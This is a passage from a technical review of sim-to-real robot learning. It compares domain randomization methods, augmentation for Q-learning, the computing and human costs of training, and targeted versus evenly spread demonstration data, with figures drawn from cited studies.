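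Too much variation harmed learning in a simulated moon landing where only the strength of the main engine varied, from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing harder, but uniform sampling picks a strength between 8 and 11 only a quarter of the time, and the policy trained this way failed with weak engines. Training only on strengths of 8 to 11 gave better results over the full range, including with engines stronger than any used in training.

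Designers rarely know in advance which settings are hard, especially when many parameters interact. Active domain randomization searches for them during training:

1. A group of small networks, the samplers, proposes settings within ranges that the designers have fixed.
2. The policy attempts the task in each proposed environment and in a reference environment with default settings.
3. A classifier tries to work out from the recorded states and actions which kind of environment each attempt came from.
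4. The samplers earn more reward when the classifier can easily recognize an attempt as coming from a randomized environment. An extra term pushes the samplers apart so that they don't all propose the same thing.
5. The policy trains on the attempts in the proposed environments.

Once the policy can handle a setting, its behaviour there looks more like its behaviour in the reference environment, and the samplers move to other settings. In the landing task, the samplers drew engine strengths almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until about 800,000, and finally on weak ones. The policy ended up close to one trained on the hand-picked range. On a small physical robot arm, Mehta and colleagues tested five policies per method on 25 goals each, under several torque or friction settings. Active domain randomization performed about as well as uniform sampling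 or better, with more consistent results.

Unusual behaviour is only a rough sign of difficulty. A policy that correctly uses more thrust when the engine is weak also behaves unusually, so the samplers may keep returning to a setting the policy has already mastered. They can also oversample impossible settings. When Mehta and colleagues let engine strength go down to 6, the samplers concentrated on values at which the lander almost always crashed, and the policies became useless. The researchers identified the problem from the lopsided sampling and narrowed the range. Uniform sampling would have included the impossible settings without making them noticeable.

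### Unstable value estimates

Altering images can destabilize reinforcement learning in another way. Many methods learn Q(s, a), the expected total reward introduced earlier, partly from their own estimates. After the robot receives reward r and reaches the next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) explain in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* that randomly altering the images of both s and s′ makes the learning targets noisy. Suppose s′ is worth 10, but the half-trained network estimates 8 when the table looks green and 12 when it looks red. With γ = 0.99, the target for the same action in the same situation then varies by almost 4, depending on the table's color in the altered image. The network trained on these targets is also used to compute the next ones, so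 the errors can grow.

The alteration can be valid and still cause this problem. Optimality invariance, the condition for validity given earlier, applies to the true values, and a half-trained network's estimates don't yet satisfy it. Hansen and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call *over-regularization*. If the network learns only from altered images, their variety can dominate training before the network has learned the task, making its estimates for ordinary images less accurate too.

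Their method, SVEA, always computes the target from the unaltered next image. It then trains the network to predict that target from both the original and the altered version of the current image:

½ (Q(s, a) − target)² + ½ (Q(τ(s), a) − target)²,

where τ(s) is the altered image. The part of the system that chooses actions learns from unaltered images only. It still benefits from the altered ones because it shares its image-processing layers with the value network.

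They tested SVEA on a simulated arm, using random filters that change an image's colours and textures. All three methods in the table also shift images by a few pixels. The test environments had new camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. Each figure averages five training runs.

| Training method | Reach a mark: training scene | Reach a mark: test scenes | Push a cube: training scene | Push a cube: test scenes |
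|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random filters | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| Filters on both images | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

In the reaching task, filtering both images improved success in new scenes but reduced it in the original scene. In the harder pushing task, it reduced success in new and original scenes alike. SVEA used the same filters and almost completely avoided the loss in the training scene, so most of the harm came from where the altered images entered the calculation rather than from how varied they were. An engineer who saw only the fall from 76 to 13 per cent might have concluded that the policy couldn't tolerate such strong variation and reduced the variation unnecessarily.

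### Worse results in ordinary conditions

A policy can train without trouble and still give up some success under nominal conditions. Li, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *ARSTAG*, measured this with a system in which language-model agents build a simulated scene from a photograph, generate demonstrations and train a policy on them. In one simulated task, picking up a screw, they left out one group of variations at a time, collected the demonstrations again and trained a new policy with the same training budget. The groups were:

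- execution, meaning control delays, knocks to the arm and failed grasps from which the demonstrator recovers;
- geometry, meaning the size and position of the table and the height of the robot's torso;
- background, for which they used 539 panoramic images that also supply the lighting.

They then tested each policy with the group in question held fixed, varied within the training range, and varied beyond it. The other groups continued to vary.

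| Group | Test condition | Trained with all groups | Trained without this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | fixed | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| | within range | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| | beyond range | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Geometry | fixed | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| | within range | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| | beyond range | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Background | fixed | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| | within range | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| | beyond range | 70.0% | 0.0% |

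Leaving out either geometry or background variation raised success under fixed conditions from 72.5 to 87.5 per cent, but the policy trained without varied backgrounds failed every time the background changed, a drop far too large to be chance. Execution variation did not measurably reduce success. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so each rise is a difference of six successes, with a standard error of about 3.5, and either could be chance on its own. Finding the same rise in both cases makes it more likely that the added variation really reduced success, though both rises are measured against the same result for the full recipe.

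Whether a group of variations is worth its cost depends on how often the conditions will change. Let q be the share of the time that the robot works under the fixed conditions, with changes inside the training range otherwise. Leaving out geometry variation gains 15 points in the fixed conditions and loses 7.5 in the others, so it pays when

15q > 7.5(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

The loss for backgrounds is 77.5 points, and leaving out background variation is worthwhile only when q is above 84 per cent. These thresholds are rough because there were so few trials, but they suggest that a robot in a closed cell with constant lighting may do better without varied backgrounds, while a robot near a window needs them.

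Part of the drop in performance may occur because the same number of demonstrations has to cover more variety. In a separate test with all groups varied, success rose from 27.5 per cent with 200 demonstrations to 52.5 per cent with 500 and 62.5 per cent with 1,000. The policy was still improving, so more data might have reduced the drop under fixed conditions, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

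### A quadruped that did not need randomized physics

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, question whether randomizing a robot's physics is worthwhile. They trained a four-legged robot, the Laikago, to trot and pace in simulation without it, and the policies worked on the real robot straight away. Other researchers' earlier policies for the same robot had needed further adaptation on the hardware. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policies received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the robot's motors responded softly to errors in joint position, so unexpected contact with the ground disturbed the robot less.

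To check this, Xie and colleagues trained pacing policies without the velocity estimate and trotting policies with stiff motor control. Both kinds failed on the real robot, with or without randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and control delay during training. In simulation, they then measured how large a disturbance each policy could take and stay upright for ten seconds. Randomization usually didn't help and often made the policies less robust, even to changes in the parameters it varied. Pacing policies without the velocity estimate could carry an extra 18 kilograms on average when trained on one fixed mass, but only 9 when trained on varied masses. The sideways push they could withstand fell from 22 to 13 newtons.

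Control delay was the exception. Randomizing the full set of parameters raised the delay that these pacing policies tolerated from 12 to 38 milliseconds. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay in their sound design, by up to 20 milliseconds, tolerance rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the real robot. The robot didn't need the extra margin because its actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, but Xie and colleagues note that another quadruped, the Minitaur, has enough delay to make such training necessary.

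They also trained the sound trotting design with the full set of randomized parameters, and its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and in reality. They advise diagnosing in simulation which parameters a policy is sensitive to, and randomizing or modelling only those the simulator gets seriously wrong.

The evidence has limits. Xie and colleagues trained three policies for each design, and most of their direct comparisons with and without randomization used designs that were already flawed. Their policies also had no memory, so they had to find one gait for every combination of mass, motor gain and delay, which is when the grip example predicts conservative behaviour. A policy with memory might lose less speed and gain more tolerance. Xie and colleagues accept that policies with memory need varied terrain in training to learn to walk over difficult ground,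 though they consider terrain part of the environment, not the robot.

Tiboni and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their box-pushing task. The property they changed between trials was the box's centre of mass, but they describe randomizing further parameters as crucial for smooth operation on the real robot. The two findings are compatible because the Laikago simulator was already accurate enough for a well-designed policy to transfer, whereas pushing a box involves friction and contact forces that are hard to measure. In both cases, the useful variation covered something that might have been wrong in the simulator.

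### Widening only while success holds

To avoid overwhelming the policy, Tiboni and colleagues make training as varied as possible subject to a minimum success rate. Their method, DORAEMON, solves

maximise H(ν_φ) subject to G(θ, φ) ≥ α,

where ν_φ is the distribution of simulator settings, H its entropy, G the probability that policy θ succeeds on settings drawn from it, and α the required success rate, which they set to 0.5. The designers have to define success, for example as getting the box within 3 centimetres of the target. After each batch of training, the method moves to the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies two conditions. The estimated success rate must be at least α, and the new distribution must stay close to the current one. If success has already fallen below α, the method first looks for a nearby distribution on which the policy does better, which usually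 means narrowing the ranges again.

DORAEMON estimates success on a proposed distribution by reweighting the episodes it has already used for training, whereas ADR tests the edges of its ranges. Suppose that in the last 100 episodes the policy succeeded in 10 of 20 with low friction and 72 of 80 with high friction, a success rate of 82 per cent. A proposed distribution would make the two equally common, so each low-friction success counts 50/20 = 2.5 times and each high-friction success 50/80 = 0.625 times. The estimate is (10 × 2.5 + 72 × 0.625)/100 = 70 per cent. This is above an α of 0.5, so the method can accept the change.

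The required success rate, α, doesn't have to be high. In a demonstration by Tiboni and colleagues, a cart must balance on a slope, and its motor is too weak for steep ones. Suppose the limit is 30 degrees and the policy can balance on every slope up to that. If slopes are drawn uniformly between −m and m degrees, with m above 30, it succeeds in 30/m of the episodes. With α = 0.5, the range can grow until m = 60, when half the episodes are impossible. With α = 0.9, it stops at about m = 33. In their experiment, which used a more flexible distribution, policies trained with different values of α all learned to balance on every feasible slope. A low α wastes more practice, but it also makes the range less likely to stop growing before it includes everything the policy could learn.

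On the box-pushing task, DORAEMON did better than the alternatives:

| Training distribution | Success in simulation, full ranges | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| ADR | 30.5% | 8 of 30 |
| Method of Mozifian and colleagues | 37.8% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 18 of 30 |

With 30 real trials each, the difference between 18 and 14 successes could easily be chance, but the differences from ADR and the fixed ranges are too large to be. Tiboni and colleagues think ADR fell behind because it widened its ranges more slowly, so it might have caught up with longer training. The comparison between DORAEMON and the fixed ranges is more informative because both randomized the same 17 parameters, and the order in which the policy met the variation made the difference between 18 successes and none.

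DORAEMON doesn't prevent wide variation from lowering performance in ordinary conditions. In a simulated hopping task, Tiboni and colleagues set the return that counts as success at 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. Each time, the method widened the variation and let typical performance fall towards the threshold. The constraint also applies to the average over all settings, so a policy could satisfy it while doing badly in the ordinary ones. In two other simulated tasks, performance declined late in training as the distribution spread into harder or impossible settings, and the researchers kept the best policy from earlier in the run. They suggest that when designers know roughly what the real physics is like, keeping the distribution centred there as it grows may help, although this makes the optimization harder.

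## What each approach costs in data, computing and human time

Wide variation takes data and computing even when it does no harm to the finished policy. With the 29 shapes and 81 colours available in VIMA, where Peng and colleagues tested DFA, one object has 29 × 81 = 2,349 possible appearances. Two objects have 2,349² combinations, or about 5.5 million. If a diagnosis shows that one object's colour caused the failure, the software needs only 81 versions of the demonstration, including the original. That is about 68,000 times fewer scenes than the full set of combinations, but broad randomization only samples from that set, so the ratio doesn't measure the actual saving.

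### How many combinations a policy has to see

Suppose a simulator draws 1,000 random scenes with two objects. The scenes cover less than 0.02 per cent of the possible combinations, but each colour appears on each object about 12 times and each shape about 34 times. The chance that any colour is missing from either object is below one in a thousand. If the effect of one object's colour on the policy doesn't depend on how the other object looks, these scenes may be all the policy needs.

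Broad randomization needs many more scenes when the difficulty lies in a combination of factors. A policy might handle green objects and green targets separately but fail to see a green object on a green target. Showing each of one object's 81 colours at least once takes about 400 randomly drawn scenes on average. Showing all 81² = 6,561 pairs of colours for the two objects takes about 61,000, and showing all 5.5 million combinations takes nearly 90 million. A policy seldom needs every pair, since many of the colours look alike, but the number of scenes needed depends far more on how many factors interact than on how many there are.

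Varying one factor at a time needs even fewer scenes, only the 216 single changes counted earlier for two objects. These are enough if the factors act separately, so that a policy that handles a blue mug and a low table also handles a blue mug on a low table. They don't cover failures caused by a combination, such as a robot missing a glass mug only when the tablecloth is blue. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) collects real demonstrations this way, changing exactly one factor in each. It then tests the policy with several factors changed at once, which would reveal a harmful combination.

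Even an exhaustive set of images can be practical to render. Handa and colleagues rendered 5 million randomized images of a cube in a robot hand in just under a day, and further random changes during training turned each image into several examples. At that rate, 5.5 million scenes would also take about a day, but adding one more factor with ten values would raise that to 11 days. The simulator labels the images automatically, so no human demonstrations are needed. But a policy that learns by trial and error has to practise in the scenes, which takes much more computing than rendering them.

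### The computing bill for OpenAI's hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, measured how much extra training randomization required in OpenAI's original block-turning system. Without randomization, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block, which took 1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers. With every randomization switched on, it needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours, to perform equally well in simulation. Most of the extra time went into learning to handle varied physics. The extra training was worthwhile because, on the real hand, the fully randomized policy averaged 18.8 successes in a row, compared with 1.1 for the policy trained without randomization.

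The team ran the simulations on 384 machines with 16 processor cores each and updated the policy on one machine with 8 graphics processors (GPUs). This system produced about 2 years of simulated experience an hour. With an eighth of the equipment, training took about 5.5 times as long to reach 20 successes in a row, so the larger system used about 45 per cent more machine time in total.

The Rubik's cube policy took far more computing and experience. Akkaya and colleagues trained it continuously for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 cores each. It accumulated roughly 13,000 years of experience, 130 times as much as the 2018 block policy. These figures cover a research project rather than a single training run with a fixed setup, since the team kept improving the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network during training. Starting again after each change of network would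 have wasted weeks or months of training, so they trained each new network to imitate the old one and continued from there.

Handa and colleagues estimated what the block-turning systems would cost to train on rented cloud computers, using list prices from October 2022 for all of them:

| System | Computers | Training time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2018, manual ranges | 384 machines with 16 cores, 8 GPUs | 50 hours | $14,280 |
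| OpenAI 2019, ADR | 400 machines with 32 cores, 32 GPUs | 14 days | $215,685 |
| DeXtreme, manual ranges | 8 GPUs | 34 hours | $554 |
| DeXtreme, ADR | 8 GPUs | 60 hours | $977 |

The figure for OpenAI's ADR policy is probably about four times too high. It is the price of running all of OpenAI's usual equipment for the block task for two weeks, but Akkaya and colleagues report training the policies in that comparison at a quarter of their usual scale, which would cost about $54,000. OpenAI's two best block policies came from longer runs and would have cost more. At the same list prices, the equipment for the Rubik's cube costs about $1,450 an hour, or roughly $1 million a month.

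### How far the price has fallen

With manual ranges, the computing cost fell by a factor of 26 between OpenAI's 2018 system and DeXtreme. Only a small part of this drop came from using less simulated experience, which Handa and colleagues put at about 42 years for their manual policy, against 100 for OpenAI's. The cost of one simulated year fell from about $143 to $13. Because the table uses the same price list throughout, that decrease reflects better hardware and software, not cheaper cloud rental. DeXtreme's hand also had fewer fingers to simulate.

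For a closer comparison, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) rebuilt OpenAI's randomized block task, with the same model of hand, in *Isaac Gym*, the simulator that DeXtreme later used. A policy with memory reached 37 successes in a row after about 6 hours on a single GPU, compared with the 17 hours they give for OpenAI's cluster. At the cloud prices in Handa and colleagues' estimate, the single-GPU run would cost about $25 and OpenAI's $4,900. Both results are from simulation only.

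Older systems simulated the physics on ordinary processors and copied the results to the GPU and back at every step. Isaac Gym keeps the physics, the rewards and the learning on the GPU, which can run tens of thousands of environments side by side. Because of such parallel simulation, *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes robust policies as a matter of minutes instead of days. Some recent training times on desktop equipment are:

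- 15 minutes on one gaming GPU for a humanoid robot to learn to walk with randomized physics, rough ground and random pushes, as Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*;
- 3 minutes for a humanoid walking task in *UniLab* (2026), which moves the physics back to a fast desktop processor and leaves the learning to the GPU;
- under 15 minutes on an older gaming GPU for the camera-based policies in *Squint* (2026).

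Short training doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a low-cost robot hand to turn a cube, randomizing friction, mass and sensor noise. Training took about 35 minutes on one gaming GPU. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy completed a median of 3.5 rotations in a row, while DeXtreme's ADR policy, trained for 60 hours on eight GPUs, had a median of 17. The hands and cameras differed, and Zakka and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the cube getting wedged between the fingers and the palm. They suggest adding cameras and using more accurate collision shapes.

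Randomization still multiplies the training a policy needs. Seo and colleagues note that it makes exploration harder and can push humanoid training back up to several hours. But if it multiplied training time by 33, as it did for OpenAI's block, a five-minute run would take just under three hours. Few projects would reject broad randomization to save a few hours on one desktop computer.

### The people behind a simulator

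The human work has not decreased at the same rate. Before any training starts, someone has to build the simulated robot and its objects. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues modelled 26 separate pieces with 66 movable joints. Pieces with sharp edges made the simulated cube jam too easily, so they bevelled every edge by about 1.4 millimetres. They calibrated the cube's physics only roughly because ADR would vary it anyway, so here broad randomization used computing in place of careful measurement.

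Someone also has to write the reward. Zakka and colleagues argue that this is hard to automate because the reward expresses what people want the robot to do. They add that it usually takes several attempts, because policies learn odd ways to earn the reward. Their team put policies on six kinds of robot in under eight weeks, though most of the policies trained in minutes. Seo and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which engineers run a policy on the robot, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again. Faster training shortens each cycle, but people still have to run the robot and work out what went wrong.

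DeXtreme's log shows how long this can take. On 29 March 2022, the longest run of successes on the real hand was 10. Wider randomization ranges, a larger network and random disturbances raised it to 43 by late July. ADR then raised it to 70 on 20 August, and ADR with deeper networks to 112 ten days later. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the longest run tends to grow with the number of attempts. The team spent five months reaching a policy whose final training run cost less than $1,000, a small fraction of even one engineer's salary over that time.

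Andrychowicz and colleagues describe robot breakages as one of the main difficulties of their project. Repairs took time and often changed how the hand behaved, so the team had to collect some results at different times. For the next version, Akkaya and colleagues enlarged a pulley in the wrist, and its tendon then lasted more than three times as long as usual. Both approaches can require such repairs, since diagnosis that relies on robot trials wears out the same parts.

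### The people behind a diagnosis

A DFA user provides one demonstration and one answer per failure, which might take a few minutes for a simple task. In the coffee-machine study described earlier, students recorded about two demonstrations a minute.

More of the work comes before the first failure, when designers have to prepare the concept list and the image editor. Peng and colleagues don't estimate how long this preparation would take for a real kitchen.

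A team can also diagnose a policy by testing it, without asking a user. Zha and colleagues estimate which factor's demonstrations would improve a policy most, and say this takes roughly 10 to 20 robot trials for each pairing of a policy with a factor. To save effort, they study the factors in pairs and train several policies on different amounts of data for each pair. For five factors in simulation, this took 12 policies. At 15 trials each, a physical robot would need 180 trials. Their real trials last at most 40 seconds, so the robot would move for no more than two hours, but someone has to rearrange the scene between trials. Some factors are awkward to change at all, which is why they left table height out of their real experiments. They also tried comparing how the policy's network represents training scenes and new scenes, which requires pictures of the new scenes but no robot trials.

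### When a diagnosis pays for itself

A diagnosis is worth making when it costs less than the data it saves. If F is the cost of the diagnosis in hours, n the number of demonstrations it makes unnecessary and c the hours each one takes, it pays when

F < n × c.

Take a team that trains a robot from real demonstrations and has a list of eight factors. Assume that:

- making the policy robust to one factor takes 30 demonstrations, the number Zha and colleagues start with;
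- each demonstration takes 3 minutes, including arranging the scene;
- testing the policy's sensitivity to one factor takes 15 trials of 2 minutes each;
- two of the eight factors cause the failures, and the tests identify them correctly.

Covering all eight factors takes 240 demonstrations, or 12 hours. The diagnosis takes 120 trials, or 4 hours, and covering the two factors it identifies then takes 60 demonstrations, or 3 hours. Diagnosing first therefore takes 7 hours in total, 5 fewer than covering all eight factors.

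Diagnosis saves less time when more factors are harmful. With m harmful factors, it avoids 30 × (8 − m) demonstrations, which would take 1.5 × (8 − m) hours. This exceeds the 4 hours of testing only if m is 5 or less. With six harmful factors, the tests would take 4 hours and save 3 hours of demonstrations.

Under the same rule, broad randomization makes more sense once a good simulator exists. An extra factor may then take only a few more hours of unattended computing and almost no human time, so c is close to zero and even a short diagnosis is hard to justify. A team without a simulator has to compare F with the months it might take to build one. If a user can reliably name the cause in a few minutes, F is tiny and the diagnosis is almost always worthwhile.

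One policy may also serve many sites. The team in the example spends 12 hours once to cover all eight factors, however many sites use the policy. If two sites fail for different reasons, diagnosing and repairing both takes 14 hours, so broad variation takes less time. But if a thousand robots all fail on glass mugs, the team can use one diagnosis to repair them all. The team should therefore count how many different diagnoses it will need, which may be far fewer than the number of robots.

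The count is harder when users disagree about what a mug is, because somebody has to ask each household. In DFA the households also do much of the work, and every diagnosis begins after the robot fails in someone's home. A manufacturer that counts only its own engineers' hours will underestimate F, because it omits the user's time and anything the robot broke.

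## Targeted and evenly spread variation compared on the same budget

A diagnosis that saves hours is worthwhile only if the resulting policy works as well. A fair comparison gives both approaches the same amount of new data and tests them in the same unfamiliar conditions. Some published comparisons don't do this. In *WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026), one robot arm repeated a pick-and-place task while a second rearranged the objects around it. A pretrained policy fine-tuned on the resulting data succeeded in 95.83 per cent of trials with varied target positions, against 8.33 per cent for a version fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations. But the first version had 480 extra episodes, while the second had 16 demonstrations in all. As Kabir and colleagues acknowledge, the datasets differ in size as well as variety, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

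No published experiment appears to compare, on the same task, ADR with augmentation of features that a person has flagged. Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with manually chosen ranges, and Peng and colleagues compared people's answers with random copying. The two methods also need different equipment, a simulator for ADR and an image editor for DFA. The closest available tests compare targeted and untargeted variation within imitation learning.

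### Random copies and people's answers

Peng and colleagues ran their fine-tuning test in DFA's three simulated environments. Each policy trained on a demonstration of the task it had failed, plus edited copies. The copies differed in how the software chose which concept to vary:

- With no human feedback, it varied all the concepts at random.
- With feedback from people who had seen only the failure, it varied the right concept as often as those people had named it, and otherwise chose at random.
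- With feedback from people who had also seen a counterfactual demonstration, it did the same at their higher rate of accuracy.
- With perfect feedback, it always varied the right concept.

They tested each fine-tuned policy on 10 more versions of the task and found that more accurate feedback made fine-tuning more efficient. They give no success rates for the four conditions in the text.

No participant actually taught a robot in this test. Human feedback entered only as the accuracy rates from the study of 20 people, which makes the ordering partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of cases in which people name the right concept. Expected success is then roughly

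p × (success with perfect feedback) + (1 − p) × (success with random copying).

If perfect feedback gave 80 per cent and random copying 40 per cent, people who were right half the time would get 60 per cent, and people who were right nine times in ten would get 76 per cent. If perfect feedback beats random copying, more accurate answers must give better results. The experiment can establish only that varying the right concept beats varying everything, for these policies and this amount of data.

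The test also left out the most damaging mistake, in which people wrongly accept a relevant feature as irrelevant and so produce false examples. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only on failures caused by irrelevant features, where copying the demonstration is correct, so no policy was trained on those false examples.

Random copying is at a disadvantage when there are few copies. Suppose that an object's colour caused a failure in VIMA, and the software can generate only 81 scenes. Varying that colour alone covers all 81 possible colours. If the software instead draws the colour and shape of both objects at random for each scene, it will miss about 37 per cent of the colours for that object, and the policy will also have to cope with unfamiliar shapes. But if a shape causes the next failure, only the random copies will have prepared the policy for it. Peng and colleagues did not score that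 case separately.

People can also diagnose a policy by watching it work. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) looked for the conditions in which its policies failed and collected demonstrations there. In two tasks, fitting a nut and fitting a Tower of Hanoi disk, the researchers were surprised that the policy could insert the part without much difficulty but had trouble picking it up. They suggest that augmentation may be insufficient without knowing where the policy fails. The finding is a good reason to watch the robot before collecting data, though it doesn't measure how much data that saves.

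### Building a curve for each factor

In the work of Zha and colleagues, a measurement makes the diagnosis, and nobody has to say what caused a failure. Their *factored scaling curves* estimate how much a policy has gained from the demonstrations of each factor, then use this to predict which further demonstrations would help most. The procedure is:

1. Start with a set of demonstrations that each change one factor, for example 30 for each of five factors.
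2. Remove the demonstrations for one factor, or for a pair of factors, and train a policy on the rest. Measure its success in test conditions that vary all the factors.
3. Put the removed demonstrations back in stages, training and testing a new policy each time.
4. Fit a curve to the results, usually four of them, and extend it to predict success after K more demonstrations of that factor or pair.

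The curve has the form

Φ(n) = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ, with a > 0 and b < 0,

where Φ is the predicted success rate, n is the number of demonstrations for the factor and m the number of all the others. The failure rate, 1 − Φ, therefore falls as a power of the size of the whole dataset. Each extra demonstration helps less than the one before.

Suppose that lighting and table texture together account for 60 of 150 demonstrations, and that including those 60 raises the policy's success rate from 40 to 55 per cent. The dataset has grown from 90 to 150, a factor of 5/3, and failures have fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, a drop of one quarter. Another 100 demonstrations would increase the dataset by the same factor, to 250. The curve then predicts another drop of one quarter, to about 34 per cent failures, or 66 per cent success.

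Suppose the policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time without the 60 demonstrations that vary camera position and distractor objects. With them, it again succeeds 55 per cent of the time, because the full dataset is the same as before. Those demonstrations reduce failures by only a tenth, so 100 more such demonstrations should bring success to about 60 per cent. The method's standard rule would give the whole budget to lighting and texture, with 50 demonstrations each.

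Zha and colleagues mostly drew curves for pairs of factors because a pair covers a wider range of dataset sizes, which makes the trend easier to distinguish from noise. The person running the method chooses which factors to pair.

### Results with the same number of new demonstrations

The simulated tests used a robot arm that put a tomato on a plate, inserted a peg in a hole, or pulled a cube closer with a tool. The "visual" versions varied table texture, lighting, camera position, distractors and background. The "spatial" versions added table height, object position and the robot's starting pose. Zha and colleagues compared their method with equal spreading, which collects the same number of demonstrations for every factor, and with a greedy rule that gives everything to the factor with the lowest success rate. The success rates after 100 new demonstrations were:

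| Task | Factored scaling curves | Equal spreading | All to the worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 64.4% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Peg insertion, visual | 45.3% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Peg insertion, spatial | 57.9% | 49.5% | 52.7% |
| Pull cube, visual | 83.5% | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Pull cube, spatial | 83.4% | 78.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 66.9% | 55.4% | 58.5% |

With only 20 new demonstrations, the averages were 54.9, 48.1 and 50.8 per cent. Re-Mix, an existing algorithm that sets each factor's share of the data by comparing training errors, averaged 47.2 per cent with 100 demonstrations, 8 points below equal spreading. A poor diagnosis can therefore give worse results than no diagnosis.

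Most of the method's 11.5-point lead over equal spreading comes from the two visual tasks with the peg and the cube. Some of this lead may be due to chance in training. Zha and colleagues tested each policy in at least 3,000 simulated trials, so chance in the trials themselves matters little. But on the visual cube task, equal spreading scored 62.7 per cent with 20 new demonstrations and 56.6 per cent with 100, while Re-Mix fell from 61.9 to 28.7 per cent. Valid extra data should rarely do so much harm, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs or sets of demonstrations, though Zha and colleagues don't report how much.

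Equal spreading also needed no diagnosis. The budget counts new demonstrations but not the policies that the method trains and tests to draw its curves. At the 2 minutes per trial and 3 minutes per demonstration assumed in the earlier example, the roughly 180 robot trials needed for five factors take 6 hours, enough time to collect 120 demonstrations. Equal spreading could therefore collect 220 new demonstrations in the time the method needs to run its diagnosis and collect 100.

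The variant without robot trials predicts higher success when the network's representations of training and test scenes are more similar. In three simulated tasks with 100 new demonstrations, it averaged 66.9 per cent, compared with 68.6 for the full method and 64.1 for equal spreading. On the spatial cube task, it scored 73.4 per cent, below the 78.5 for equal spreading. It still requires training all the policies, but computing time usually costs less than an operator's time.

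Zha and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, where it did better than the alternatives in every task. Its largest leads over the strongest alternative were 25 points for folding a towel, 21 points for putting a computer mouse in a drawer, and 26 points for placing a tomato on a plate. The policies for the first two tasks were fine-tuned from π0, a pretrained general-purpose policy. In the drawer task, the curves favoured lighting and table texture, and predictions for that pair from at most 60 demonstrations closely matched the results with 80 and 160.

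These are the largest leads from tests with only 12 to 20 trials per policy. With 20 trials each, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so even a 26-point lead could be due to chance. Wins in the same direction on several tasks make chance a less likely explanation for the overall result.

### Why the worst factor is not always the best to fix

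Giving all the data to the worst-scoring factor may not raise average success the most, because a low score only measures current performance. Suppose a policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time when the table height changes and 50 per cent of the time under new lighting, and both conditions are equally common. If 100 demonstrations at new heights would raise success there to 36 per cent, the average would go from 40 to 43 per cent. If 100 demonstrations under new lighting would raise success there to 75 per cent, the average would go to 52.5 per cent. The task may be harder at some table heights, so each demonstration there improves the policy less.

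Demonstrations of one factor can also help or harm performance on others. A scaling curve includes these effects because it measures success across all the test conditions, while the greedy rule evaluates each factor separately. On the spatial cube task, the greedy rule's score fell from 73.3 per cent with 20 new demonstrations to 62.5 per cent with 100. Concentrating on one factor may have made the policy worse at the rest, although other methods' scores varied as much without an obvious cause.

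Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, found a similar effect on a real robot. They varied object position, table height and camera position, and scored partial progress as well as success. From a limited number of trials, a statistical model learned to predict the score in every combination. They then retrained the policy in two ways, with new demonstrations from the same number of combinations:

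- where the robot had failed in the trials;
- where the model confidently predicted the lowest scores, including combinations nobody had tried.

For setting a cup upright, the combinations with predicted failures did start out worse, averaging 0.23 out of 3 against 0.50 for the observed failures. But collecting demonstrations on the predicted failures raised the average score over all combinations by only 0.45 points, compared with 0.61 for the observed failures. In a longer task, putting a block in a covered pot, collecting demonstrations on the observed failures led to larger gains for every pairing of table height and camera, ranging from 0.36 to 1.85 points out of 6, against 0.08 to 0.84 for the predicted failures.

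The two sets produced similar gains at the combinations where Liao and colleagues had collected demonstrations. At the other combinations, which the robot had not practised, demonstrations at the observed failures produced larger gains. Liao and colleagues can't yet explain why. They also did not retrain a policy on evenly spread demonstrations, so the experiment compares two kinds of targeting but doesn't show whether either works better than even spreading.

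### When spreading the data works better

Zha and colleagues also tested a rule that divides the budget among all the factors in proportion to their predicted gains. On the pick-and-place task, where the factors mattered about equally, this rule scored 70.2 per cent with 100 new demonstrations. Putting everything into the top pair scored 62.0 per cent (64.4 in another part of the paper), and equal spreading, which ignores the predictions, scored 64.3. The task therefore favours weighted spreading and provides little support for dividing the data evenly.

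On the visual cube task, by contrast, one pair of factors clearly dominated. The top-pair rule scored 83.5 per cent and weighted spreading scored 49.8 per cent. On the real drawer task, they scored 66.7 and 33.3 per cent. Zha and colleagues recommend looking at the curves first, then concentrating on one pair if it stands out or spreading the data if the predicted gains are similar.

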